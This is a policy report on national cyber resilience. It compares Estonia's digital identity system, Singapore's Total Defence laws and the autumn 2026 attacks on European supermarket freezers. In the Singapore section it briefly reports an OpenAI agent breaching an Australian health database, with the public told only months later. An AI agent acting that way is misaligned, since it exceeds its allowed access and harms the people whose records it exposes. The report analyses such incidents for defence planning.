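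Raieste and colleagues credit alternatives to the card with keeping the country running. People could also identify themselves by mobile phone, using a system that didn't rely on the faulty chips. The claim is plausible, since a country with only the card would have had to choose between accepting possible forgeries and shutting down many online services. But the state had about two months between the warning and the suspension, and nobody had found an attacker using the flaw. The case is therefore good evidence for having alternatives, but much weaker evidence of how Estonia would manage if an attacker struck first.

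Estonia's alternative ways of signing digitally failed together at midnight on 1 January 2026, when a shared software library stopped accepting the messages that confirm whether a certificate is valid. Some users could no longer sign with the identity card or with either of the two main phone systems, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. Ambulance crews completed their records on paper, and transfers were unavailable at four banks. Some disruptions ended before midday, but the last services came back only at 2.51 p.m., almost 15 hours after the failure began, according to RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2026) for January. The doctrine would measure the tolerable outage for this function in minutes.

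Simple arithmetic shows why the shared library mattered so much. Suppose each of three signing methods fails on one day in 100, for unrelated reasons (these figures are again invented). All three would fail together on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If all three also relied on a component that fails on one day in 1,000, the country would lose every method about once in three years, even though that component is ten times as reliable as any of them.

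The doctrine partly covers this problem. One of its principles is that no critical trust function should depend on a single product, which the January failure plainly violated. But it formally recommends only that no single compromise should take down more than one layer of the backbone. All three signing methods belong to the same layer, so losing all of them could still satisfy that rule. A stricter rule would require at least one alternative in each layer to work without any software that the others use.

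Critics of shared services can also point to Moldova. *Moldova takes down 80+ public services after cyberattack* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that hackers broke into government systems in October 2026 and stole information on roughly a third of the population, and that officials shut down 82 public digital services. Estonia's separate registers should make a single theft of that size harder, but an attacker who could forge identities might still get into many of them.

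The paper accepts that a shared backbone is the most rewarding target in the country for attackers. It argues for spending more to protect a few services and keeping several versions of each, because many separate agencies would never reach the same standard alone. This is persuasive for a state as small as Estonia, which doesn't have enough specialists to secure a different login system in every ministry. RIA's *Cybersecurity is a matter of national sustainability* similarly warns that organisations left to their own judgment would produce a fragmented system that couldn't respond well. The argument holds only if the versions really are separate, and Estonia's record of keeping them separate is mixed.

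### Rules, people and early disclosure

Because most attackers try the easiest way in first, the third policy would give every regulated organisation a short list of mandatory controls, whatever the rest of its risk assessment concludes. Independent auditors would replace self-assessment for the systems the country can't lose. The state would also write the tougher standard into its own contracts, so that suppliers have a commercial reason to meet it. The amended Cybersecurity Act, in line with EU law, already extends compulsory requirements to many more companies and institutions, but the paper recommends stricter treatment of the top tier.

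There is evidence that Estonia still needs to enforce basic security practices. In 2025 attackers compromised remote-access devices at two government authorities that hadn't installed updates in time, according to RIA's *Cyber Security in Estonia* (2026). The same weakness let an intruder into Helsinki's school network, even though Estonia's state is much more digital than Finland's.

Under the fifth policy, the government would plan its cyber workforce as a whole, including professionals, reservists, students and ordinary citizens. Estonia currently divides cybersecurity management among multiple institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity Strategy 2024–2030*. Separate budgets encourage them to compete for the same few people. Raieste and colleagues want a shared plan, annual figures on how many specialists leave each role, and one national response team that any ministry can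 call at any hour. Teachers would be paid to spend time in the agencies they teach about. For the rarest skills, such as testing advanced AI systems, Raieste and colleagues see no realistic option except pooling staff with allies.

The sixth policy aims to protect public trust by requiring public bodies and essential companies to disclose serious incidents publicly within 24 hours, using rehearsed channels and templates. According to the paper, a long campaign against a democracy aims to make the country look broken to its own citizens, and an attacker gains most while the government stays silent. EU law already requires many organisations to warn the authorities within a day of a significant incident. The proposal would extend that duty to informing the public. Such a rule would have helped Vastaamo's patients, who learned of the breach long after the company must have known.

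Reporting a break-in quickly is risky, because first accounts are often wrong and a government that keeps correcting itself may also lose trust. Aviation investigators deal with this by publishing a preliminary report and a full one later, and the paper recommends following their example. Estonia has more experience with openness about how officials use personal data. Since 2017, citizens have been able to see which officials looked up their data, when, and on what legal basis.

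### The record since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought a new rise in denial-of-service attacks. RIA recorded 487 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 756 in 2025. Most came from pro-Russian groups, joined in 2025 by pro-Palestinian ones. The share of attacks that caused disruption fell from nearly a fifth at one time to about one in eight in 2025 (95 attacks), and these usually interrupted a website only briefly.

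The number of disruptive attacks fell for two years in a row while the total rose. This is much better evidence that the defences worked than a fall in the disruptive share, which could simply mean that attackers had added many feeble attempts. RIA's *DDoS attacks* explains that each attack on a protected website helps its staff improve the filters. RIA is assessing its own work, though it would be hard to hide a bank going offline. Estonia has become good at resisting the type of attack that embarrassed it in 2007, but this doesn't establish how it would cope with an AI-assisted intruder who enters a system undetected and stays there.

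Total incidents have gone the other way.

| Year | Incidents with an impact |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,237 |
| 2022 | 2,672 |
| 2023 | 3,314 |
| 2024 | 6,515 |
| 2025 | 10,185 |

Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) recorded 1,232 incidents in June 2026. Liisa-Ly Pakosta, the minister for justice and digital affairs, said in August that attacks had increased exponentially since 2022 and that a large part could be linked to Russia (The Brussels Times, *Estonia steps up security measures against Russian emails*, 2026). But official figures show that 84 percent of the incidents in 2025 were fraud, phishing or links that redirect people to malicious sites, which suggests a less military picture. People in Estonia lost €29 million to fraud that year, about €21 per resident.

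AI plays a larger role in these crimes than in attacks that flood websites with traffic. Estonian, like Swedish, no longer protects its speakers much from foreign scammers. RIA reports that criminals now use AI to write phishing messages and build fake sites, and it expects AI-generated scam calls in Estonian within a few years. So far the callers have been human, including fluent speakers recruited by foreign call centres. Data embassies do not protect people who enter their codes on a fake bank page.

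Accidents caused far more disruption than denial-of-service attacks did. RIA counted 917 other service disruptions in 2025, almost ten for every disruptive attack, and most came from human error or faulty software and equipment. In December, a firewall change at the American company Cloudflare took down the websites of Estonia's parliament, government and police, along with the national login service, for about 20 minutes. A fallback that works after an accident will often work after an attack too, so accidents give Estonia practice in responding to attacks. Attacks are worse mainly because an attacker can also target the fallback.

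Backups limited the damage for some victims. In January 2026 ransomware encrypted 11 servers at a water company in Ida-Viru County, apparently after entering through a device with an outdated operating system. Staff restored the servers from backups with little disruption to operations. The family medical centre had lost its backups a month earlier and couldn't do the same.

### Who may switch off a system?

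The fourth policy, the most contentious, is for the law to authorise certain actions in advance, such as isolating a compromised machine, and for a court to review them afterwards. Raieste and colleagues argue that defenders who have only hours to respond can't wait days for permission. AI tools could contain minor incidents within set rules before anyone had looked at them. A regulator could also suspend an unsafe top-tier system or force it onto its fallback, much as an aviation authority grounds a fleet.

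Grounding a system makes sense only if it has a fallback that works. In October 2026, AI helped uncover a serious flaw that had gone unnoticed for years in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The flaw also affected Estonian sites, according to Деловые ведомости's *Брешь в безопасности потрясла интернет от Токио до Хельсинки* (2026). After a warning from Lithuania's cybersecurity centre, the country's Register Centre suspended almost all its services from a Wednesday until the following Monday, as Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian security department takes website offline over PHP vulnerability* (2026) reports. By that Friday, the cybersecurity centre had recorded no related incidents. The shutdown may or may not have prevented an attack, but it left Lithuanians for five days without services of a kind that the Estonian doctrine would allow to be down for only minutes.

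The Lithuanian case also weakens the argument for compulsion, because a warning was enough. A regulator needs the power to compel mainly for owners who ignore warnings, and according to the paper, the threat of compulsion is likely to matter more than its use.

Abuse is a more serious worry than inconvenience. A law that lets officials quickly enter or disconnect private systems would also help a future government that wanted to silence a newspaper during a crisis. In January 2026, Iran's rulers cut the country's internet traffic to about one percent of normal to contain unrest. Estonia has independent courts and a free press, and nobody is proposing anything similar there. But emergency powers tend to remain after the officials who promised to use them carefully have left office, and a court ruling three weeks after an election would come too late for a news site that was blocked before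 the vote.

Raieste and colleagues warn that an attacker could win by provoking a democracy into becoming a surveillance state. To prevent this, they propose independent oversight, tools that collect no more data than they need, and time limits on any order to suspend a system. They would also use contracts instead of legal powers wherever a contract would be enough. They leave the hardest details to lawmakers, including how much evidence an official needs before acting and who compensates a company cut off by mistake. RIA had already called in 2025 for a review of the cybersecurity and crisis management laws, which gives Estonia an opportunity to settle these details.

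A narrower version of the law would probably keep most of the benefit. It could let a defender disconnect a machine for a few hours on specific technical evidence, but require a judge's approval to extend the order, read the machine's contents or take any action on a media company's systems. That would be enough to stop malicious software from spreading through a hospital overnight, and would be much less useful to a minister who wanted to retaliate against someone.

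## Singapore: Total Defence backed by strong legal powers

Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, asks citizens and companies to prepare voluntarily, as the Nordic countries do, but it relies much more on legal orders backed by fines and prison sentences. In 2018 it gave officials the power to order a private company to disconnect its computers. Estonia is still debating whether to do the same.

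Singapore introduced Total Defence in 1984, 19 years after independence. It marks Total Defence Day every 15 February, the anniversary of the British surrender of Singapore to Japan in 1942. The government's Total Defence website describes the five original pillars. Military defence means armed forces that the whole country supports, and civil defence means spotting threats, responding and recovering. Economic defence is an economy that can recover from a crisis. Social defence is trust between people of different races and religions. Psychological defence is the will to defend the country's way of life. The term is broader in Sweden, where it also covers countering foreign deception.

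Digital Defence became the sixth pillar of Total Defence in February 2019. MCI and MINDEF's joint announcement, *Total Defence Strengthened with Addition of Digital Defence as the Sixth Pillar* (2019), called on Singaporeans to be secure, alert and responsible online. S Iswaran, then the communications minister, described digital technology as a double-edged sword for such a connected country, according to Pioneer's *New Digital Defence Pillar Added to Total Defence Framework* (2019). Singaporeans had seen an example of the risk seven months earlier, when the government disclosed that attackers had copied the personal data of 1.5 million patients, more than a quarter of the population.

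### Practising without power or the internet

Citizens and companies rehearse together in Exercise SG Ready, which the government launched in 2024.

| Year | Organisations | What they practised |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 500 | Power, water and food disruptions, disinformation, phishing and drone attacks |
| 2025 | More than 1,000 | Long power cuts after an unknown group spread ransomware by phishing |
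| 2026 | More than 1,000 | Poor digital connections and long power cuts |

In 2025 the Singapore Business Federation and the defence ministry ran a phishing test with about 7,000 employees of some 200 organisations (Tech Edition, 2025). At the federation's own building, a simulated attack shut down the power and trapped people in the lifts.

Singapore's 2026 Total Defence exercise ran from 1 to 15 February. On the first afternoon, several organisations simulated an hour-long outage of their non-emergency apps, according to Total Defence's *Exercise SG Ready*. Schools simulated losing power or their internet connection, and executives of investment companies discussed how they would cope with a long outage. The digital minister advised anyone who can't get online to listen to FM radio (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*), which is useful to households that still own a radio.

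These figures measure participation, so a firm that held a morning's discussion counts the same as a school that switched off its lights. The phishing test could provide a better measure. If the organisers repeated it each year with equally convincing emails and published the share of employees who clicked, outsiders could see whether practice was helping.

### What owners of essential systems must do

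Companies and agencies that run essential services can't opt out. The Cybersecurity Act of 2018 works in four steps:

1. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity, who heads the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), designates a computer system as critical information infrastructure if an essential service depends on it. There are 11 sectors, including energy, water, health care, banking and telecoms.
2. The owner must follow a binding code, assess its risks every year, arrange an audit at least every two years and join national exercises when the commissioner requires it.
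3. If attackers get in, the owner must tell CSA within hours.
4. CSA can question staff and demand documents. In a serious case it can order the owner to remove malicious software or disconnect a machine, and its officers can enter the premises. Refusing is a criminal offence.

CSA and the military rehearse with these owners. The largest Exercise Cyber Star so far, held in 2025, involved nearly 500 people from all 11 sectors. The Digital and Intelligence Service, which Singapore created in 2022 as its fourth military service, carries out the military's part. FCC Singapore, a business chamber, reports that the service planned to deploy teams to telecoms, energy, transport and other key sectors from June 2026 and to give skilled reservists roles suited to their expertise.

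The government tightened the binding code in July 2026. Previously, an owner needed one board member who understood cyber risks. According to *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* (Lee, 2026), the whole board is now accountable and must review, at least once a year, a written plan for managing and recovering from attacks. Owners must also use a detection tool developed by a defence ministry centre. By the end of 2027, their ordinary business systems will need the highest level of a national security certificate, which covers 22 areas.

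Business systems matter because attackers often enter through them. *Keynote address by Minister Josephine Teo* (Teo, 2026) describes a failed attempt on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker had no experience of industrial equipment, but used commercial AI tools to get into the office network and find a server connected to the control system.

Singapore is trying to use the law to create the management commitment that distinguished Finland's stronger companies. A board could comply by approving a document that nobody reads, so how quickly companies fix security flaws will be better evidence of commitment than how many hold a certificate.

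### SingHealth and UNC3886

The stolen patient data belonged to SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics. The Committee of Inquiry's public report (2019) found that the attacker entered the network in August 2017, most likely through a phishing email, and spent months moving through it. On 11 June 2018 staff noticed failed attempts to log in to the patient database. Between 27 June and 4 July the attacker copied names, addresses and identity numbers, along with the medication records of about 160,000 patients. The attacker searched repeatedly for the records of the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong.

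A database administrator spotted the unusual queries on 4 July and stopped them, but CSA heard about the attack only on 10 July, a month after the first signs. The committee found that staff lacked training and that people in key roles had failed to act in time. One manager held back partly because he worried about the pressure that a report would bring. An administrator account had the password "P@ssw0rd". The committee considered the attacker highly skilled but concluded that the theft had not been inevitable. The data protection regulator fined SingHealth S$250,000 and its IT company S$750,000. (A Singapore dollar is worth about 78 US cents.)

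On 18 July 2025, K Shanmugam, the minister who coordinates national security, announced that UNC3886, a group the security company Mandiant has linked to China, was attacking critical infrastructure. He gave few details, to avoid helping the attackers. The following February, CSA's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026) gave a fuller account, reporting that UNC3886 had attacked all four of the country's major telecoms operators. In one case the group got past a firewall through a zero-day and took a small amount of technical data. In another it used rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. It also gained limited access to critical systems, but not enough to interrupt services.

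The operators themselves detected the intruders and told the authorities. More than 100 defenders from six agencies and the four companies then worked to contain the attack in an operation lasting over eleven months. The Star's *Singapore mounts largest cybersecurity op against UNC3886, more than 100 cyberdefenders activated* (2026) dates the operation's start to March 2025, four months before the public learned of the attack.

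The clearest change since SingHealth is in the response after detection. In 2018 warnings got stuck inside the IT company, but by 2025 the operators had a legal duty to report and did so to agencies they had trained with. Teo credits years of planning, exercises and trust. That is plausible, although she is judging her own government's work, and CSA hasn't published how long the intruders went undetected.

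The lack of disruption is weaker evidence, because UNC3886 may not have wanted to disrupt anything yet. A spy in a telephone network gains by keeping the network running, unlike a thief who can copy patient records in a week and leave.

Officials also described the attack more confidently over time. In February 2026 CSA reported no evidence so far that the group had taken customer records. In June it called the attack an "attempted" intrusion, although the attackers had been inside, and in July Teo said that defenders had contained it before anyone stole sensitive customer data. A lack of evidence doesn't justify that certainty when the intruders are good at covering their tracks. The case is good evidence that Singapore has improved its response, but not that it can keep such a group out.

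### Preparing without Mythos

Singapore's agencies had no direct access to Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, but they didn't need it to respond. Eight days later, CSA warned companies that frontier models could cut the time needed to write an exploit from months to hours, and urged them to patch internet-facing systems immediately. Bank chiefs met the financial regulator, and the telecoms regulator told operators to update their plans to account for faster attacks, according to Sun (2026), in *Operators of critical services in S’pore must urgently raise defences*.

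The government also sought partners, signing an agreement with Microsoft on 12 June on testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). That same day, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign users from its newest models. Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, then asked how Singapore would secure its access and how far behind the frontier it could accept being.

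The digital ministry replied that frontier models help with cybersecurity and advanced research, but that these uses account for a small share of demand and capable models are already available for most others (MDDI, 2026). It said export controls and geopolitics will continue to affect access, so Singapore should be realistic, make the most of what it can get and use several suppliers. The ministry didn't say what lag would be acceptable.

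Singapore's experience suggests that investing in an AI lab doesn't secure early access to its models. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. In October, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government that includes evaluating Anthropic's models. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports Anthropic's confirmation that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. Local organisations can apply to Anthropic's verification programme like anyone else. More than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency use Claude Code to build and maintain public digital services, so the state now depends on a supplier that another government can restrict.

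Shanmugam compared the strongest AI tools to powerful weapons and accepts that access to them should be limited. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that his main request to AI companies was for immediate information when something goes wrong. An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health database in June, and the public learned of it only in September. A company gives up much less by issuing a warning than by sharing an unreleased model, so Singapore may find it easier to get companies to agree to warnings, but it has no obvious way to make a foreign lab comply.

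The Cybersecurity Strategy that Shanmugam launched in October 2026 strengthens CSA's national command centre and adds a filter, due in 2027, that will block known phishing and malware sites. The government also plans to use the "best available" AI models for defence, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026). CSA is already testing AI-assisted security work with suppliers. A new taskforce of more than 20 experts will advise the telecoms and media sector, but its report isn't due until the first half of 2027. Anyone may be able to download a model as capable as Mythos Preview by then, based on the Singapore Consensus estimate.

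In March 2026 the government also piloted a public exercise in which people received simulated scam calls that used AI to impersonate officials. CSA (2026) counted about 4,800 reported phishing attempts in 2025, down 21 percent, while ransomware cases rose slightly, from 159 to 165. The fall in phishing is hard to interpret, because people are less likely to report an email that fools them. CSA also detected 284,300 infected systems, up 142 percent, partly because detection improved.

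### Orders against falsehoods and foreign campaigns

Singapore's ministers can have posts removed under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) and the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act (FICA), a power that Sweden's psychological defence agency lacks. A separate law covers manipulated content about election candidates.

| Law | Who decides | Possible orders | Maximum penalties |
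|---|---|---|---|
| POFMA, 2019 | Any minister | Publish a correction; remove or block a falsehood; stop a repeat offender's site from earning money | Five years in prison for knowingly spreading a harmful falsehood, ten if bots or fake accounts are involved; S$1 million for a platform that ignores an order |
| FICA, 2021 | Home affairs minister | Remove or block content; restrict accounts; hand over information | 14 years in prison and a S$100,000 fine for the most serious secret interference |
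| Election content law, 2024 | Returning Officer, the official who runs the election | Remove or block manipulated content | One year in prison and a S$1,000 fine; S$1 million for a platform |

Suppose someone posts an AI-made video in which the finance minister announces that a large bank has run out of money. Under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), a minister can order action against the post after concluding that it makes a false statement of fact and that acting is in the public interest. A government office then issues the order. Often the poster has to add a correction notice while the video stays up, but the minister can also order its removal.

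Anyone who disagrees with an order has to obey it first. They ask the minister to reconsider, and if the minister refuses, they can appeal to the High Court. The government says a case can reach a judge in as little as nine days. The court can cancel the order if the statement was true or an opinion, if the person didn't communicate it in Singapore, or if obeying is technically impossible. It can't cancel the order on appeal just because the minister misjudged the public interest. During an election, senior civil servants take over these decisions from ministers.

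FICA applies where the home affairs minister suspects that someone is acting online for a foreign government or other foreign principal. Appeals go to a three-member tribunal chaired by a Supreme Court judge. The tribunal's decisions are final, and the ordinary courts can examine only whether officials followed the correct procedure. The law also lets the government designate people as politically significant, who must then declare foreign donations and connections.

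The election law is much narrower. It bans realistic, digitally made or altered content that shows a candidate saying or doing something they didn't say or do, even if the content flatters them. The ban applies from the formal calling of the election until polls close, and was first in force for the 2025 general election. A campaign can last as little as nine days, so a court is unlikely to settle a dispute before people vote. The government would have to use POFMA against a fake recording of an official announcing that polling stations have closed, because the election law covers only fake content about candidates.

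The government's main argument is that it needs to act quickly. A false report about a bank can empty its cash machines in an afternoon, long before a judge could hear the case. Ministers also stress that POFMA covers facts, not opinions, and that a correction notice lets readers see both versions. They defend FICA's tribunal by saying that evidence about foreign campaigns often comes from secret intelligence.

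Critics of both laws, including Human Rights Watch and the International Commission of Jurists, object that politicians can label their opponents' statements false, and that people may keep quiet to avoid the trouble of an appeal. The early record supports them. The first four POFMA cases, in late 2019, concerned two opposition politicians, an opposition party and a website hostile to the government. A minister called this a coincidence. Ministers later used the law widely against false claims about COVID-19. The courts sometimes disagree with a minister. In 2021 the Court of Appeal set aside part of an order against the opposition Singapore Democratic Party but upheld the rest.

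In July 2024, the government ordered five platforms to block 95 accounts, the largest known use of FICA. The government linked 92 of the accounts to a coordinated network that had posted about Singapore's change of prime minister. This is close to what the law's supporters had in mind, although outsiders can't check the intelligence behind the orders.

The critics have the stronger case on who should decide when to issue a correction. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the ministers who issue corrections are often the people the posts criticise. Readers who distrust the government also won't believe its corrections. Another country could keep the quick correction notice but let an independent regulator decide when to issue it, and let a court consider the public interest as well as the facts.

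### What depends on Singapore's size

Singapore has one level of government and four major telecoms operators, so the heads of every company involved in the UNC3886 response could meet in one room. The governing party's large majority also lets it pass laws quickly and keep policies in place for decades. A federal country with hundreds of local utilities would have to negotiate far more to carry out the same plan, and its constitution might not allow a law like POFMA.

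Other measures depend much less on size. Any country could make whole boards accountable for cybersecurity or require essential services to report break-ins within hours. Singapore will require every home router on sale to meet a higher security standard by the end of 2027. A country with a larger market could do this more easily, because manufacturers would lose more sales by staying out.

Singapore's small size and centralisation also concentrate risk. One group attacked all four major operators in the same campaign. The government plans to extend its own detection tool to all 11 sectors, which should help defenders recognise an attack in one sector that they have already seen in another. But if attackers learned to evade the tool, they could use the same method against hospitals, power stations and banks. Similarly, one mistaken entry in the national filter could block a legitimate site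 for everyone who relies on the filter. Like Estonia with its signing methods, Singapore will need ways of detecting intruders that don't all rely on the same software.

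## The refrigeration attacks of autumn 2026: one campaign, several countries

On one night in November 2026, someone raised the temperature of supermarket freezers across Europe, including in Finland, Sweden and Estonia. France had suffered a much larger attack of this kind three weeks earlier. The two waves provide a rough natural experiment on national preparedness, though the countries also differed in many other ways.

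### Two Sunday nights

Overnight from Sunday 11 to Monday 12 October, attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at about 700 French retail sites. Freezers briefly warm their cooling coils to melt the ice on them, but the changed settings kept the coils heating. The official French report, CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), records large losses of goods and at least 15 fires. The victims included Carrefour, Leclerc, Casino and Intermarché stores, as well as small butchers, a slaughterhouse and cooperative food factories. The attackers also targeted equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

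The official report doesn't give an exact temperature or total losses. Xinhua's *La France accuse l'Iran d'être responsable de la cyberattaque contre les frigos* (2026) relays a French broadcaster's account that the attackers set a target of 50°C and caused losses of several million euros. Yli-Rahnasto's *Seinäjoen ruokatavarakaupat ovat varautuneet kyberhyökkäyksiin* (2026) puts the value of the ruined food in the tens of millions. Averaged over 700 sites, €5 million would be about €7,000 per site and €50 million about €71,000. A small butcher could probably absorb the smaller loss but might have to close after the larger one.

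The second wave came in the early hours of Monday 2 November. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that retailers again found freezers set to 50°C. A manager in southern Sweden said that heat was blowing into the freezers and his staff could not change the temperature. *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (Coker, 2026) lists affected supermarkets in nine countries. A week later, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) put the count at 11 or more countries and reported that the victims included three sites of France's national blood service.

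Most figures for the second wave, including those in ABC News' *Freezers at supermarkets in several European countries hit by apparent cyberattacks* (2026), come from companies, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Country | Reported effect in November | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | More than 50 stores, including 15 of Carrefour's more than 700 | Companies and press; not official |
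| Sweden | Six Coop stores and "a limited number" of ICA stores | Retailers |
| Ireland | SuperValu cleared chilled and frozen food from 13 stores as a precaution | Retailer |
| Estonia | One Selver store | Retailer |
| Finland | A few cases, mostly in smaller grocery shops | Police; official |
| Britain | "A couple of instances" | Head of the national cybersecurity agency; official |

How much food a store lost depended partly on how soon someone noticed. The Estonian company Kitman Coldtech reported that attackers had turned one client's refrigeration up to 50°C, but that it responded within minutes and there was no significant damage. The client was probably the Selver store. The company's own account doesn't say how long it took to get everything working again. In Belgium, the installation company Sabcobel began mobilising technicians at 1 a.m. for about 20 of the hundreds of units it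 manages. The Belgian supermarket chain Delhaize temporarily offered a smaller range of fresh and frozen food, but its distribution centres and deliveries ran normally.

A fast response is much easier at one site than at many. Suppose a repair company has five technicians and each visit takes two hours. A single shop has its freezers working again within two hours, but if attackers hit 50 shops at once, the last repairs are finished after 20 hours, and those shops' frozen food is probably lost.

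### Why the controllers were exposed

A refrigeration controller is a small computer that switches cooling and defrosting on and off. Shops or their contractors connect it to the internet so that a technician can check a freezer without driving to it. If the controller can be reached directly from the public internet, anyone who scans for such devices can find it, and a weak password may be all that keeps them out. *The Nordic Tighten Cyber Defences* (Teige, 2026) reports that the attacks in Sweden mainly involved one manufacturer's older equipment, which had weak passwords. Elsewhere, attackers reached controllers made by Danfoss, a Danish company, and Copeland, an American one. Both manufacturers responded to the French attack by explaining that most of the hacked controllers were old models, which they had stopped selling and no longer patched.

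In an October 2025 newsletter, Danfoss had already described attacks through its controllers on supermarkets in Russia at the start of the war in Ukraine, and on another 40 stores in Israel. It said none of them had adequate protection around the device. The same newsletter announced a firm end to support for these older products. Recent European cybersecurity law is meant to make manufacturers look after their products for longer. Martin reports that Danfoss gave it as a reason for ending support, since continuing would oblige the company to keep supplying security updates.

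The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to support products for their expected lifetime, but only from December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, a month before the French attack, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, but they have no legal duty to fix flaws in the controllers already installed in shops. A freezer can easily outlast its software support, and a grocer has no obvious reason to replace one that still keeps food frozen.

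### Who did it, and did they use AI?

On 9 November France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. CERT-FR bases this on several clues. The attackers used the same computers for the attack and to search for industrial equipment in ways the unit is known for. They also used a scanning tool that the unit regularly uses. A news outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October, and investigators found traces of Farsi. Traces of a language are easy to plant, so the shared computers are better evidence. The Paris prosecutor also cited internet addresses that led to devices in Iran. The unit had already claimed attacks on Israeli refrigeration equipment in March and April. Iran routinely denies such operations and had not answered the accusation by the evening of 9 November.

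French officials had promised consequences for Iran (Satter and Stargardter, 2026, *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks*). France summoned the Iranian ambassador and asked its European partners for sanctions, and the prosecutor requested arrest warrants (Poireault, 2026, *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*). Bernardi and colleagues' term for this is avoidance, an attempt to deter the next attacker. It may well be worth doing, but it can't protect anyone from an attacker nobody identifies.

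It is reasonable to guess that the two waves were one campaign, but this has not been established. Both involved the same temperature, the same hour of the week and similar equipment, which suggests the same attackers. But the French attack had been in the news for three weeks before the second wave in November, so someone else could have copied it. The French report doesn't cover the second wave, and a spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity agency thought it might never be possible to identify those responsible.

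Investigators have not reported any use of AI in either wave. The French report doesn't mention AI. The Belgian spokesperson was worried about the growing use of AI in attacks generally, but on 2 November her agency did not know whether it was used in this one. The attackers hardly needed it because, according to CERT-FR, Shahid Kaveh has had programs that scan for and control several brands of industrial equipment since at least June 2024.

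The case is still relevant to AI because it tested defences against attacks that are easy to repeat. Once a program can find a controller, log in and change a setting, attacking the 700th shop takes almost no extra effort, while every shop still needs its own technician. AI could make it quicker to write such a program for water pumps or ventilation. A country that struggled to deal with the freezer attacks should expect to struggle with attacks on those systems too.

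### What three weeks' notice achieved

Finland acted quickly on the warning from France. Its National Cyber Security Centre searched for refrigeration controls that outsiders could reach. From 13 October, the day after the French authorities learned of the attack, its specialists contacted owners and worked to close off access, according to *Finland Confirms Refrigeration Cyberattacks* (Teige, 2026). On the day of the second wave, *Kylmälaitteiden lämpötilahäiriöitä havaittu K-kaupoissa* (Koskela, 2026) reported temperature faults in a few small stores of the K chain. The centre confirmed on 6 November that attacks had caused damage in Finland. It credited preparation and fast action with preventing more, but did not say how many sites were affected (Teige, 2026). The police have since opened an investigation, according to *Poliisi tutkii epäilyjä pakastinten hakkeroinnista* (Demokraatti,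 2026).

The Finnish authorities support the idea that the French attack helped to protect Finland. Juha Tretjakov, a specialist at the centre, said on 2 November that the situation could have been clearly worse without the advance warning, though the centre was judging its own work (Demokraatti's *Kyberturvallisuuskeskus* (2026)). He also said that only a few dozen of these devices had been openly reachable when the centre sent its warnings. The warning therefore probably helped, independently of Finland's large stockpiles, but it saved a few dozen devices at most. A more precise estimate would require knowing how many the centre had closed off by 1 November and how many of the rest the attackers tried.

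Norway started at about the same time, but its difficulty was identifying the owners of exposed systems. A business security council (Næringslivets Sikkerhetsråd) scanned the internet after the French attack and found several dozen exposed refrigeration systems. A scan gives an internet address, which may belong to a telecoms company's customer whose name the searcher can't see. Seglsten (2026), in *Har avverget flere angrep mot norske kjøleanlegg*, reports that finding the owners took detective work and that the council could not identify and warn all of them. The council believes it averted several attacks, but Seglsten's publication, Digi, reported that hackers had got into two Norwegian cold stores.

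Sweden had also warned operators before the attacks reached its stores. On 2 November its incident response team was in contact with the affected companies and offered support to any others that suspected an attack (CERT-SE, *Cyberangrepp mot uppkopplade frys- och kylsystem*, 2026). Yet a government briefing on 10 November described several thousand vulnerable devices that outsiders could still reach. It isn't clear how many of them controlled refrigeration. The next day the government published *Förstärkt uppmaning om att se över cybersäkerheten* (Regeringskansliet, 2026), a stronger appeal to organisations to review their cybersecurity. This second appeal suggests that many owners had not acted on the first warnings or had never received them.

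Exposure can fall within days, as it did in France. Thousands of supermarket fridges were still exposed on 14 October, according to Euronews' *Thousands of supermarket fridges still exposed after cyberattacks* (2026). Coker's magazine reported that by the 15th the number of exposed Danfoss controllers in France had dropped by 71 percent. France is also missing from Coker's list of countries where the second wave hit supermarkets. This is consistent with closing off controllers having worked, though the attackers may have moved on to other countries. A 71 percent drop also leaves 290 of every 1,000 previously exposed controllers still exposed, which would not stop an attacker who can try them all in one night.

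The simplest protection is to take the controller off the public internet, and three weeks should have been enough time to do that. It needs no update from the manufacturer, and the freezer normally keeps cooling without a connection. But someone had to find the device, identify and reach its owner, and persuade them to pay a contractor. The owner of a small shop may not know that the freezer is online. A lasting repair takes longer. Sabcobel found that the affected units needed physical changes as well as new software.

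Official advice didn't always fit the equipment. After the second wave, EU bodies urged organisations to check whether warnings applied to their systems, follow national guidance and install security updates quickly (CERT-SE's *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026)). Installing updates quickly is good advice in general, but it doesn't help with a controller whose manufacturer no longer issues them. Denmark's advice to replace default passwords and restrict remote access was more useful, and also covered water pumps and industrial machinery.

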